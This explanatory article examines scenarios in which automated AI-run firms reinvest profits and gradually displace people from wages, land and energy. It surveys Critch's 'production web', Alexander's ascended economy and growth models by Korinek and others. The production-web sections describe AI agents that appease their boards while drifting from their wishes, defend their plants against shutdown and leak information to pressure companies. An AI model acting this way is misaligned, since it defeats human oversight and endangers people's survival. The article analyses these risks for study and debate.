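# Could profit-seeking AI agents crowd people out of the economy?

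## What does it mean for profit-seeking machines to crowd people out?

Crowding out by machines is a scenario in the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). Automated agents run firms, put their profits into more machines and trade mostly with one another, while people lose their wages, then the power to buy what they need, and finally the land and energy that they live on. No agent in the scenario has to intend this. One version is the "production web" of the AI researcher Andrew Critch, a network of automated companies that can operate without input from outside it. (Economists also speak of crowding out when government borrowing displaces private investment, which is a different subject.)

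### The basic terms

A bakery owner's capital is what she owns and uses to produce or earn more: her ovens, her van and the money she has set aside for a second shop. In a good month she takes in $50,000 and pays $44,000 for flour, rent, electricity and wages, leaving a profit of $6,000. She can spend the profit on a holiday or reinvest it by buying another oven, which will probably increase next year's profit and give her more to reinvest.

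Her van also wakes the neighbours at five in the morning. That harm falls on them rather than her, so it doesn't appear in her accounts. Economists call it an externality, a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a decision. The smell of fresh bread is also an externality if the neighbours like it.

Now she hires a manager. She cannot watch him all day and he has purposes of his own, so she faces the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting a delegate (the agent) to act in the interest of the party that hired him (the principal). She tries to solve this by paying him a tenth of the monthly profit. Reported profit then becomes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she really wants, which includes ovens that still work and customers who still come in five years' time. The manager can raise reported profit for some months by skipping the oven service and buying worse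 butter.

An AI agent could take the manager's place. AI agents are systems that plan and take actions, such as buying, selling or hiring, with little step-by-step direction. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. Software that ran the bakery on such instructions would be an agent in both senses of the word, and the owner would have the same problem as with a human manager, because no contract lists everything that an employer wants. Hadfield and Koh argue that training objectives are incomplete in the same way, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. Human employees use shared norms to fill the gaps in a vague contract, but Hadfield and Koh consider it an open question how to build software that does the same.

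### Four ties between profit and people

The definition of profit does not include human welfare. Profit-seeking firms have nevertheless fed, housed and employed people, largely because the firms needed four things.

Firms needed workers. A bakery without bakers sells nothing, so the owner has to offer a wage that people will accept, and workers who can quit have some say in how she treats them. Firms also needed customers, even if they didn't sell directly to consumers. A steel mill sells to an oven factory, which sells to a bakery, which sells bread to people. Finally, firms had human owners, who spent the profits on their children, their retirement or luxuries, and who could dismiss a manager who served them badly.

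Finally, firms needed the permission of governments. A company exists only because corporate law creates it. It has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and without courts neither side of a contract has much reason to trust the other. The state also taxes the company, fines it and licenses its trade. AI agents had no comparable system of identity and registration when Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025. They describe two ways to hold agents to account. The law could require a registered person or company to answer for every agent that signs contracts, or it could make the agent itself a legal person, with its own assets that a court can seize. The second option would also affect the tie to human owners, because an agent with its own assets would be partway to having no owner.

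In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined a firm that gradually loses its ties to people. The firm makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, its workers with robots, and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. Then an investment fund controlled by an algorithm comes to own it, and its batteries, once used in family cars, go into trucks that carry raw materials. Any firm that wants profit has good reason to replace its staff this way, but it is harder to explain how the firm would lose its human owners and customers. As the essay acknowledges, the first automated firms must sell to people, or to firms that sell to people, and the first money invested must come from people, so humans ought to remain the customers and shareholders at the end of every chain.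 Alexander could see that chain breaking only by accident, for example if there were a hundred layers of firms and each departed slightly from what the layer below it wanted. He was more pessimistic about governments' ability to control such firms, because a firm made of software can operate across borders and its simple goal of making money rewards the search for loopholes. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive before anyone had built such an economy.

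### Three kinds of loss

People can lose wages, purchasing power or physical resources to machines, and the three do not always come together.

A worker loses wages when a machine can do her job for less than she needs to live on, whether her employer dismisses her or cuts her pay to match. She loses purchasing power when her income buys less, which can happen even if her wage stays the same. For example, she might earn $3,000 a month and pay $1,500 of it for rent and electricity. If demand from data centres and automated warehouses raises that bill to $2,250, she has half as much left for everything else. People lose physical resources when machines leave less land or water for their needs, as when a solar farm that powers computers covers a field that used to grow wheat, or a cooling plant takes the river water that used to irrigate it.

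The loss of physical resources is the gravest part of the scenario, because people cannot live without food, water and warmth. It can harm even people who earn no salary, such as a subsistence farmer who loses his field. Dividends or public payments can make up for a missing wage, and a shareholder who loses his salary to a machine may end up richer.

People's share of output can also fall without an absolute loss. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, of which most people together receive 60 and the owners of machines receive 40. Automation then raises output to 1,000 units, and most people now receive 200. Their share has dropped from 60% to 20%, but they have more than three times as much as before. If they had received only 40 of the 1,000 units, they would have suffered an absolute loss even though output grew tenfold.

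The extreme case is a model by the economists Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise. Machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines more than replace themselves, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from sound ones. As a result, prices fail to direct resources to where people want them, and the mutants spread. In every stable outcome, machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that such an economy is conceivable, but how far it applies depends on whether buyers would be unable to spot the mutants.

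### Chips and land

Whether a smaller share hurts depends on what people want to buy with it. When demand for chips rises, the price goes up, manufacturers build more factories, and after some years the price falls back towards the cost of production. In the long run, one buyer can acquire a million chips without leaving anyone else with fewer. But a higher price for land creates hardly any more of it, so how much each bidder gets depends on how rich she is compared with the other bidders.

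The economy in the example above shows the difference. Suppose it has 100 hectares of land and everyone spends a tenth of their income on land. At first most people spend 6 units in total and the machine owners spend 4, so a hectare costs 0.1 units and most people hold 60 hectares between them. After the boom they spend 20 units and the owners spend 80, so a hectare costs 1 unit and most people hold 20 hectares. If the price of a chip hasn't changed, they can afford more than three times as many chips as before, but only a third as much land.

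The arithmetic assumes that machine owners want land as much as everyone else does, which may be wrong. Also, few real resources are either completely fixed in supply or expandable at will. Builders can stack flats on a hectare of land, and a new power station adds to the supply of electricity, though it takes years to build and needs a site. Chips need electricity to run, so even a good that manufacturers can produce at will may still depend on others that they can't.

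### The scenario as five claims

For people to end up without wages, purchasing power and resources, five claims have to be true together:

1. AI agents come to run firms. They decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest, and do more than help the people who decide.
2. Competition spreads them, because firms that keep human managers lose customers or investors to firms that do not. One reason to expect this comes from Hadfield and Koh: a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, which it cannot do with staff.
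3. The profits go back into machines, and only a small part goes to wages, taxes or the owners' own consumption.
4. The agents' aims, or their owners' aims, part from the interests of most people. Software may fail to serve its owner, or it may serve a few owners faithfully at everyone else's expense.
5. Nobody can reverse it. Owners cannot take back control, customers cannot take their money elsewhere, and governments cannot tax or forbid the activity in time.

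Automation, competition and reinvestment on their own would produce a boom that might make everybody rich. The harm begins when interests diverge, and it lasts only if nobody can undo it. The whole scenario is less likely than any one of these five claims. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole scenario about 17%.

The first claim depends partly on how long a task an agent can finish alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are software problems that a program can grade. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026,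 the last with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The trend looks more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon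 trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying METR's assumptions about human working times changed the horizon's doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Agents manage less in real workplaces than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, reports that in October agents finished alone 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A business usually wants a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests.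 On METR's tidier tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours. Running a firm takes months of connected work, and failures compound. An agent that gets each of ten linked steps right 80% of the time, and cannot repair a mistake, completes all ten in about 11% of attempts.

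## How is an economy of automated firms supposed to slip away from people?

The best-known accounts of an economy without people assume agents that can run a firm for years, which no present system can do. They are thought experiments, and their writers present them that way. Alexander opened his Slate Star Codex essay by warning that it was speculative futurism. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the large-scale risks of AI, ask what would keep such stories "entirely in the domain of science fiction". A story of this kind can't show that something will happen, but it can lay out the sequence of steps required, so that readers can check whether each step has a cause.

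### The battery company and the steel loop

The battery firm in Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex at first involves people who each have their own purpose. The inventor believes that technology improves human life, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the finished car to drive her child to football practice. Each time the firm replaces one of them with a machine, one of those purposes disappears from the economy. If every firm did the same, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold to other automated companies. Growth figures might look excellent, because the companies would still open mines, build railways and make robots, but nobody would benefit.

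Alexander imagined two companies to show how firms might do without the human customers and shareholders they ultimately serve. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money or, at the right price, for the other's product. Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build and produces 10 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then produces enough steel to build five more, so after ten generations one robot has become nearly ten million without any sales to people.

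But the loop can continue only if owners let it. An owner with plenty of steel and no cash would tell the company to stop taking robots as payment. Alexander also saw that no human wants such a loop, so no firm has a reason to finance one, and it could arise only by accident. His example was a pair of pricing programs that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, though that loop changed only a listed price and used up no steel.

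The outcome of his other route to an accident, the hundred layers of firms, depends heavily on how far each layer departs from the one below. If every layer keeps 99.9% of what the layer below wanted, about 90% of the original aim remains at the top. At 99% per layer, 37% remains, and at 95%, less than 1%. This arithmetic assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected, but a supplier that strays from what its customer wants normally loses the customer.

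Alexander also considered machines that own money. A philanthropist could endow an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever. If the charity held 0.1% of the money, it would direct roughly 0.1% of the economy, and people would direct the rest according to their wishes. His ascended economy would therefore require machines to own most of the wealth. He came closest to explaining how that could happen with a ride-hailing program that takes a small cut of each fare and offers it to anyone who supplies the computing power to keep it running. The program would need no company behind it. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop the service. The example shows how a firm without an owner could survive, but not how such firms could grow to hold most of an economy.

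### The production web

Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, later told a similar story in which competition does the work that Alexander had left to accident. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives several versions of it. Version 1a goes like this:

1. Software companies sell "management assistants", which analyse a firm's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them.
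2. Firms that do not automate fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt the software.
3. The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a web that can run without input from outside.
4. The firms retire their human workers on generous terms and sell the public a wealth of cheap goods.
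5. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Courts are little help, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everybody is certain, the plants are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down.
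7. The firms no longer need to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, run down until people die out.

Critch loosely describes each firm's aim as maximising production, but the real aims are encoded in large networks of parameters that nobody can read. Companies tuned these networks for productive business practice in the early years.

The other versions change who does what. In 1b, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how the spending benefits society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or become less significant. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil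 war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

| Version | What machines take over first | How the firms handle money | What governments do | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Digital currencies | Lose track of the firms | Extinction |
| 1b | Engineering | Digital currencies | Lose track of the firms | Extinction |
| 1c | Management | Automated banks | Demand reports, then compete to loosen the rules | Extinction |
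| 1d | Deal-making | A new currency, GasCoin | React slowly to an apparent benefactor | Extinction, after a much faster takeover |
| Retelling by Critch and Russell | Management | Not specified | Learn little from audits | A costly shutdown, war or extinction |

In every version of the argument, automation increases, human control decreases, and people benefit for a long time before they suffer. The long period of benefit explains why nobody objects while objecting would still be easy.

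In version 1d, most of this happens in a little over a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, wants people to use its currency, so it gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by software that can hold money and carry out contracts by itself. The DAOs broker deals between businesses and keep a cut. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Around day 90 some begin to leak true information about companies through anonymous news sites, to make the companies more willing to deal, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO that has done well on the stock market buys real estate companies and gives away houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. In the second year three DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories that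 build factories.

Each of these factories takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. If materials never ran out, one factory would become 360 million in eleven days, more than two for every square kilometre of land. Critch does not estimate how much steel, electricity or transport this growth would need, and he declines to say how fast such a story could unfold in reality. The opening of 1d is better supported than its ending. The organisations in 1d hold their own money from the start, so the story does not have to explain how shareholders lost control of that money.

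Critch and Russell changed two things when they retold version 1a. The firms now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which they learned by imitating human business leaders. People also notice the danger while they can still act, although even in the best case a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compare the scenario to an algal bloom, which needs only sunlight and seawater, not people, and can still poison swimmers. They also compare it to the fossil-fuel industry, which people created but governments find very difficult to shut down. The fossil-fuel comparison fits less well, because oil companies resist regulation on behalf of human owners and with human customers' money. It shows how an industry can defend itself politically, but not that it could do without people. Critch and Russell's other example is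 the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible, and they expect a production web to do harm in the same way, but people were able to reverse the damage from the crash afterwards.

None of these stories comes with odds, but Critch has given some elsewhere. In the comments on his 2021 post, he gave at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology step by step until humanity dies out. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put 35% on extinction because people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability. He put another 50% on extinction because people gradually cede control after that, most likely by automating a set of industries that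 can sustain an economy without people, for a total of 85% by 2050. The second path resembles gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small replacements, but Critch now blames it on "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors. In his earlier account, boards automate unwillingly. These odds are personal judgements, not results from a model. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power.

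### The walk to the restaurant

Critch told several versions of his story to show that the order of events and the identity of the actors hardly matter. All the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to keep its course whichever participant carries out which step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people behind follow whoever is in front, and different people may be in front at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can even be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

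A process like this usually persists because of a control loop, in which a departure from the course sets off a correction, as a drop in temperature switches on the heating. On the walk, the loop is each person's wish to stay with the group, and in the production web it is competitive pressure. Suppose ten firms each sell a tenth of a country's cement, and one requires a human manager to approve every contract, which makes its cement 5% more expensive. Buyers go to the other nine, the careful firm shrinks, and the industry ends up about as automated as it would have been without that firm.

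This is why Critch thinks it may not be enough to align one company (make its software do what people intend) or to shut one down. He wants agents that strongly prefer not to push people aside, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He adds that nobody has yet worked out what that level is in any given industry.

The cement example depends on the 5% cost of human approval. If approval cost nothing, or if buyers would pay for it, the careful firm would not be at a disadvantage. Critch points to policy research on races to the top in safety standards, and he counts some agent-agnostic processes as good, including a proposed market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks. A later reviewer admired the post but thought its scenarios assume too much efficiency, because large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and their customers may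 turn against automation. Unless that backlash lasts, the objection affects how fast the scenarios unfold more than where they lead.

### A machine made of people

If competition drives the process, it may not need AI. Dominic Leggett thinks it doesn't, and argues in the 2021 conference poster *Feeding the Beast* that a dangerous superintelligent machine may already exist in the form of corporate capitalism.

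Leggett starts by defining a computer as anything that turns inputs into outputs according to rules, whether it is made of silicon, brass or people. A market is a computer by this definition, because it takes in supply and demand and produces an allocation of goods. He argues that three mechanisms make the corporate market maximise the return on capital. Limited liability lets investors pool their money without risking more than they put in, so most of them care only about the return. The law, as he reads it, requires managers to put shareholder value first, so anyone who argues for other priorities may lose their position. Competition directs new capital to the corporations with the highest returns, which can then expand.

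Leggett finds that this system has all the traits that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects of a superintelligence, such as self-preservation, a stable goal and a drive to acquire resources. Corporations protect the system by influencing politicians and the flow of information, and their demand for computers improves its ability to process information. He considers it almost certainly an existential threat, because human life has value in it only where people are needed for a return on capital.

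That exception matters a lot, since firms have so far needed people as workers and customers. Leggett credits states with human welfare and argues that corporations buy influence over states, but he doesn't measure how much. Calling a market a computer also doesn't show that it can plan or defend itself as a mind would. His three mechanisms are more persuasive as a description of the pressures that AI agents would inherit if they took over running firms, which might then have less need for people.

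### Where would a faithful firm spend the money?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, asked how the shareholders come to lose everything. An automated firm that served its shareholders faithfully would also replace its staff, join the production web and produce at full efficiency, so efficient production cannot be what harms them. He asked when the faithful firm starts spending its resources against their interests. If oxygen ran short, an agent that cared about its owner would work as hard to secure oxygen as other agents would to secure electricity for factories. He added that the argument seemed to apply equally to human traders, who also produce, save and compete. Leggett would accept that, but Christiano took it as a sign that something was missing, since he thinks most of what people produce for profit does end up as things people want.

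Critch answered with an account of a board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly, and the board corrects the program's course. The meetings slow the firm down while its rivals speed up, so the board tells the program to act without them. The program may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree on it, partly because antitrust law stands in the way of agreements between competitors. Critch therefore sees the disaster as a failure of bargaining. He also objected to calling a system simply "aligned", because small imperfections can build up: 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (That sum, like the one about a hundred layers of firms, leaves out any repairs on the way.)

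Christiano thought this answer conceded his point, because a program that keeps its board content from day to day while moving further from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. In his view, the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned, so the natural remedy is to fix those systems.

They also disagreed about saving. Critch expects agents that only want to acquire more resources to win against agents that want resources for something else, such as raising children. Christiano thinks they would win very slowly. He compared an average owner who saves 99% of income with one who saves 95% and spends the rest, and estimated that the second owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate. In that case, the second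 owner becomes about 6,900 times richer over the same period, and her share falls by 31%. She would still have far more than she needed to live, unless she needed something like land, where the amount she could buy depends on her share of total wealth.

Critch's final argument was that machines may find it easier to cooperate on simple goals than people do on complicated ones. Two countries that struggle to agree on how to protect human life might have production departments that easily agree on how to produce more. Christiano asked for a concrete case. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival for free would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should eliminate that kind of generosity. Critch gave the example of two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less because both gain from it. Such deals are plausible, but firms that still serve people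 could make them just as well, so they give no advantage to firms that have stopped.

Another commenter came closer to filling the gap by pointing out that a higher share price is not always good for shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. Suppose 100 firms, each with one owner, draw on the same underground water. A firm that pumps without limit earns its owner an extra $1 million and does $2 million of damage, split evenly among all 100 owners. That owner's share of the damage is only $20,000, so an agent that serves only her interests will pump without limit. When all 100 firms do this, each owner gains $1 million and loses $2 million, even though no agent has disobeyed anyone.

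This is an ordinary externality, however, and the owners have good reason to agree on a limit. One participant asked why faithful agents would not foresee the problem and propose the agreement themselves. Another argued that a few major powers could enforce it. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, he said, and trustworthy AI advisers would warn their leaders in time. He said this would not hold if small firms or countries could match the major powers in AI or weapons before anyone stopped them.

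### The steps without support

The early steps of the production web have reasonable causes. Competition pushes firms towards cheaper and faster methods, and boards could end up giving up supervision that all of them would rather keep. The story is weakest where it moves from owners knowing less about their firms to owners receiving nothing from them. Cancelled meetings explain why owners know less, but not why their dividends stop. To explain that, Critch needs agents that stop serving their owners, organisations that never had owners, as in version 1d, or damage to shared resources that nobody manages to halt. He also needs to explain why the plants are so well defended, because someone must have ordered or permitted the defences while people still had a say. Finally, he assumes without showing it that a handful of industries could make everything they need, including their own chips and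 spare parts.

Christiano's objection also depends on companies building faithful agents. Such agents would remove much of the danger, but he did not claim that companies will build them. He expected many customers to be fairly content with software that pleased the board and passed its audits, so commercial pressure might not make it safe. A faithful firm also protects only the people it is faithful to. The dismissed cement worker who owns no shares gets nothing from an agent that serves its shareholders perfectly. His future depends on who owns the machines and how the state uses its power to tax them.

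## How could reinvested profits let machines outbid people for land and energy?

In the ascended economy and the production web, automated firms grow by spending their earnings on more machines. If their wealth grows faster than people's for long enough, they can outbid people for anything scarce, including land and energy, while paying their bills and obeying the law. Whether this would happen depends on how long the growth can last and who owns the land and energy at the start.

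### The reinvestment loop

Suppose a fund owns 100 warehouse robots that cost $50,000 each. After power, repairs and replacements, each robot earns $5,000 a year, so the fund can buy ten more at the end of the first year and eleven more at the end of the second. At this rate of 10% a year, the fleet doubles about every seven years, but only as long as new robots earn as much as the existing ones.

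In the past, extra machines usually earned less because they needed people to work with them. As Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts capital's share of all earnings at around a quarter, so adding machines explains only a small part of modern growth. With that share, the production formula economists use most often (Cobb-Douglas) implies that doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 19%. Output per machine falls by about 40%, and the owner's return falls with it.

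Robots and software that could do almost all human work would remove this brake. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled the case in which machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, and reports in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018) that machines can then accumulate without limit. Output becomes proportional to the stock of machines. If each dollar of machines produces 30 cents a year, owners reinvest half of that, and 5 cents' worth of machinery wears out, the stock grows by 10% a year, however large it already is.

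This growth is fast but not explosive. Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising, and that requires the machines to improve as well as multiply.

### Machines that learn from their own work

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study one way this could happen. In their model, either labour or capital can do each of the economy's many tasks. Capital does a task better when there is more data about it, and doing the task produces that data. For example, an insurer that processes claims produces records that train a better claims system. Capital's productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra record helps less than the one before. In most of their simulations η is 0.2, so doubling the data makes capital about 15% more productive.

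If the data grows but the stock of machines doesn't, economic growth eventually fades. In the long run, the share of tasks that people still do shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, t has to increase sixteenfold for that share to halve, so if people did 10% of tasks in year 20, they would do 5% around year 320. Farboodi and colleagues think a fixed stock of machines might describe a period when supply chains can't deliver more computers. If instead the machines multiply but the data stays the same, the economy grows at a steady rate at best.

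When machines and data both grow, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Doubling the machines doubles output, and doubling the data as well adds another 15%, so output rises 2.3-fold. The owners then have more to reinvest per machine, and the next doubling comes sooner. In a simplified version without wear and tear, where data grows in step with machines, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took ten years, the first five would take about 39 years, compared with 50 at a steady rate, so explosive growth can look fairly ordinary for decades. After about 77 years, the number of doublings would be infinite. That is impossible in a real economy, so some limit missing from the equations would have to stop the growth before then.

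The model leaves out limits such as land, energy and raw materials. Farboodi and colleagues also assume that data never goes out of date, that every firm can use everyone's data for free, and that enough data can raise capital's productivity to any level. To get the explosive result, they treat all tasks as alike and assume that data from one task doesn't help with another. They consider this last assumption pessimistic, since sharing data between tasks would speed up growth. The assumption that data never goes out of date is hard to accept for many businesses, because a shop's records from ten years ago are a poor guide to what its customers want today.

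Differences between tasks can also slow the process. Farboodi and colleagues describe an economy with a core of tasks, such as software, that produce plenty of data for each other but little for the rest. The core automates quickly and attracts capital that could have gone elsewhere, so a stronger loop inside the core can delay automation outside it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a harder obstacle, physical tasks that are essential to all further growth. If every tonne of copper required an hour of human work underground, miners' available hours would limit copper output, however many mine-planning programs were running. In the paper's model, human work can persist when computing power is limited if the task is very expensive to automate. If computing power grows forever, human work can persist only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate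 at any price.

AI research has its own version of the loop, in which better AI does the research that produces better AI. The loop slows down when each round of progress adds less research capacity than the next round requires, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Greater ability alone doesn't keep it going, because a fixed stock of computers can run only so many automated researchers. The programs also have to need less computing power, which has the same effect as adding researchers.

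### Korinek's model of people and machines

If machines keep reinvesting their profits, they will eventually need land and power that people also need. Korinek (2018) asks how an economy would divide these resources in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest, but Korinek treats both as entities that absorb resources and supply labour. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, but he sees the same economic function in both.

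The model has three parts:

- Next year's number of people or machines is this year's number multiplied by a growth factor, which depends on how much each one absorbs. The amount that keeps the number constant is the subsistence level. For a machine, it covers power, repairs and replacement.
- Production uses human labour, machine labour and something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In Korinek's simplest example, output is Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α). T is land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the weight of land in production.
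- Markets clear, so people and machines together absorb exactly what the economy produces.

The absorption frontier is the set of combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain permanently. Suppose α is one half, there are 100 units of land, and each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year. With no machines, the land supports 100 people. They produce an average of one unit each, but one more worker would add only half a unit because the land is already crowded.

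A machine that does the work of one person therefore adds half a unit and absorbs one. The other half unit has to come from people, and each machine displaces one of them. A machine that does the work of four people adds two units at first and absorbs one, leaving one to spare.

| Machines | People the land supports if a machine does one person's work | People the land supports if a machine does four people's work |
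|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 33 | 133 |
| 100 | 0 | 130 |
| 200 | Not sustainable | 100 |
| 400 | Not sustainable | 0 |

With these values, machines start to support people once each machine does the work of more than two people. The general condition is that (1−α)A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h, where s_m and s_h are the subsistence levels. Even very productive machines help only up to a point. In the right-hand column, the first 67 machines make room for 33 more people, but the land is then so crowded that any further machine consumes more than it adds to output.

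Where the economy ends up on the frontier depends on who controls the resources. At one end, 400 machines produce only for one another. At the other end, which is best for people, there are 133 people and 67 machines. The machines use only what they need for upkeep, and people receive everything else. People earn 33 units from their labour, a quarter of what they need, and get the other 100 as owners of the land. If machines or their owners held the land instead, people could not survive on their wages.

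Korinek then assumes that machine productivity grows forever. Human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep control of all the resources, as they do at the point on the frontier that is best for them. The second is that machines have no use for the land, energy or other fixed resources needed to produce what people consume. The third is that human labour remains essential to something machines need. The second condition looks difficult to meet for energy, since computers, farms and homes all use it.

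In the model, the human population grows until everyone is at subsistence, as in Thomas Malthus's theory. This doesn't describe rich countries today, where the gain from good machines could raise living standards instead. If the population in the example stayed at 100 and kept 75 machines, each person would have 1.25 units instead of 1. Korinek's more general version allows for such a rise, and the competition for land doesn't depend on population growth.

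Korinek's attempt to measure this division is less convincing. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) uses American accounts for 2018 and counts consumption (68% of domestic spending) as what people absorbed and investment (18%) as what machines absorbed. But investment includes things that serve people, such as bread ovens and new houses. Korinek still thinks 18% is too low, because most spending on the upkeep of AI-driven companies counts as a business expense rather than investment.

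### How machines could gain ground lawfully

Machines could gain command over resources by force or by outwitting people, but neither is necessary. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists patience and productivity as two ways they could gain it within ordinary property rights.

Patience here means willingness to reinvest rather than spend. Suppose a family and an automated fund each own $1 million that earns 10% a year. The family spends $70,000 of the first year's income and reinvests $30,000, while the fund reinvests everything. If both keep to these proportions, after 45 years the family has $3.8 million and the fund has $73 million. Productivity can have the same effect. If both reinvest everything but the family's business earns 3% and the fund's earns 10%, they end up with the same two amounts. (Christiano's savers, who kept 95% and 99% of their income,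 diverged much more slowly because the difference between them was small.)

Now apply these rates to a whole economy. People start with 95 of its 100 units of wealth, and machine-run funds start with 5.

| Year | People's wealth, growing 3% a year | Funds' wealth, growing 10% a year | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 30 | 231 | 87 | 73% |
| 45 | 359 | 364 | 50% |
| 60 | 560 | 1,522 | 27% |
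| 90 | 1,358 | 26,565 | 5% |

The funds hold as much wealth as people after about 45 years. After about 90 years, people hold about 5% of the total, but their wealth has grown every year and is fourteen times what it was at the start. They can therefore buy far more of the goods that factories can make in any quantity at a steady price.

### Land at auction

Land is different, as the earlier example of the 100 hectares showed. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek treats raw materials and perhaps energy the same way, and thinks energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to computers and human labour.

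Suppose the economy in the example has 100 plots of farmland, and each plot goes to the highest bidder every year. If people and funds spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, each side gets plots in proportion to its wealth. People farm 95 plots at first, 50 in year 45 and 5 in year 90. By then, a plot costs 279 times as much as it did at first, but people have only 14 times as much wealth.

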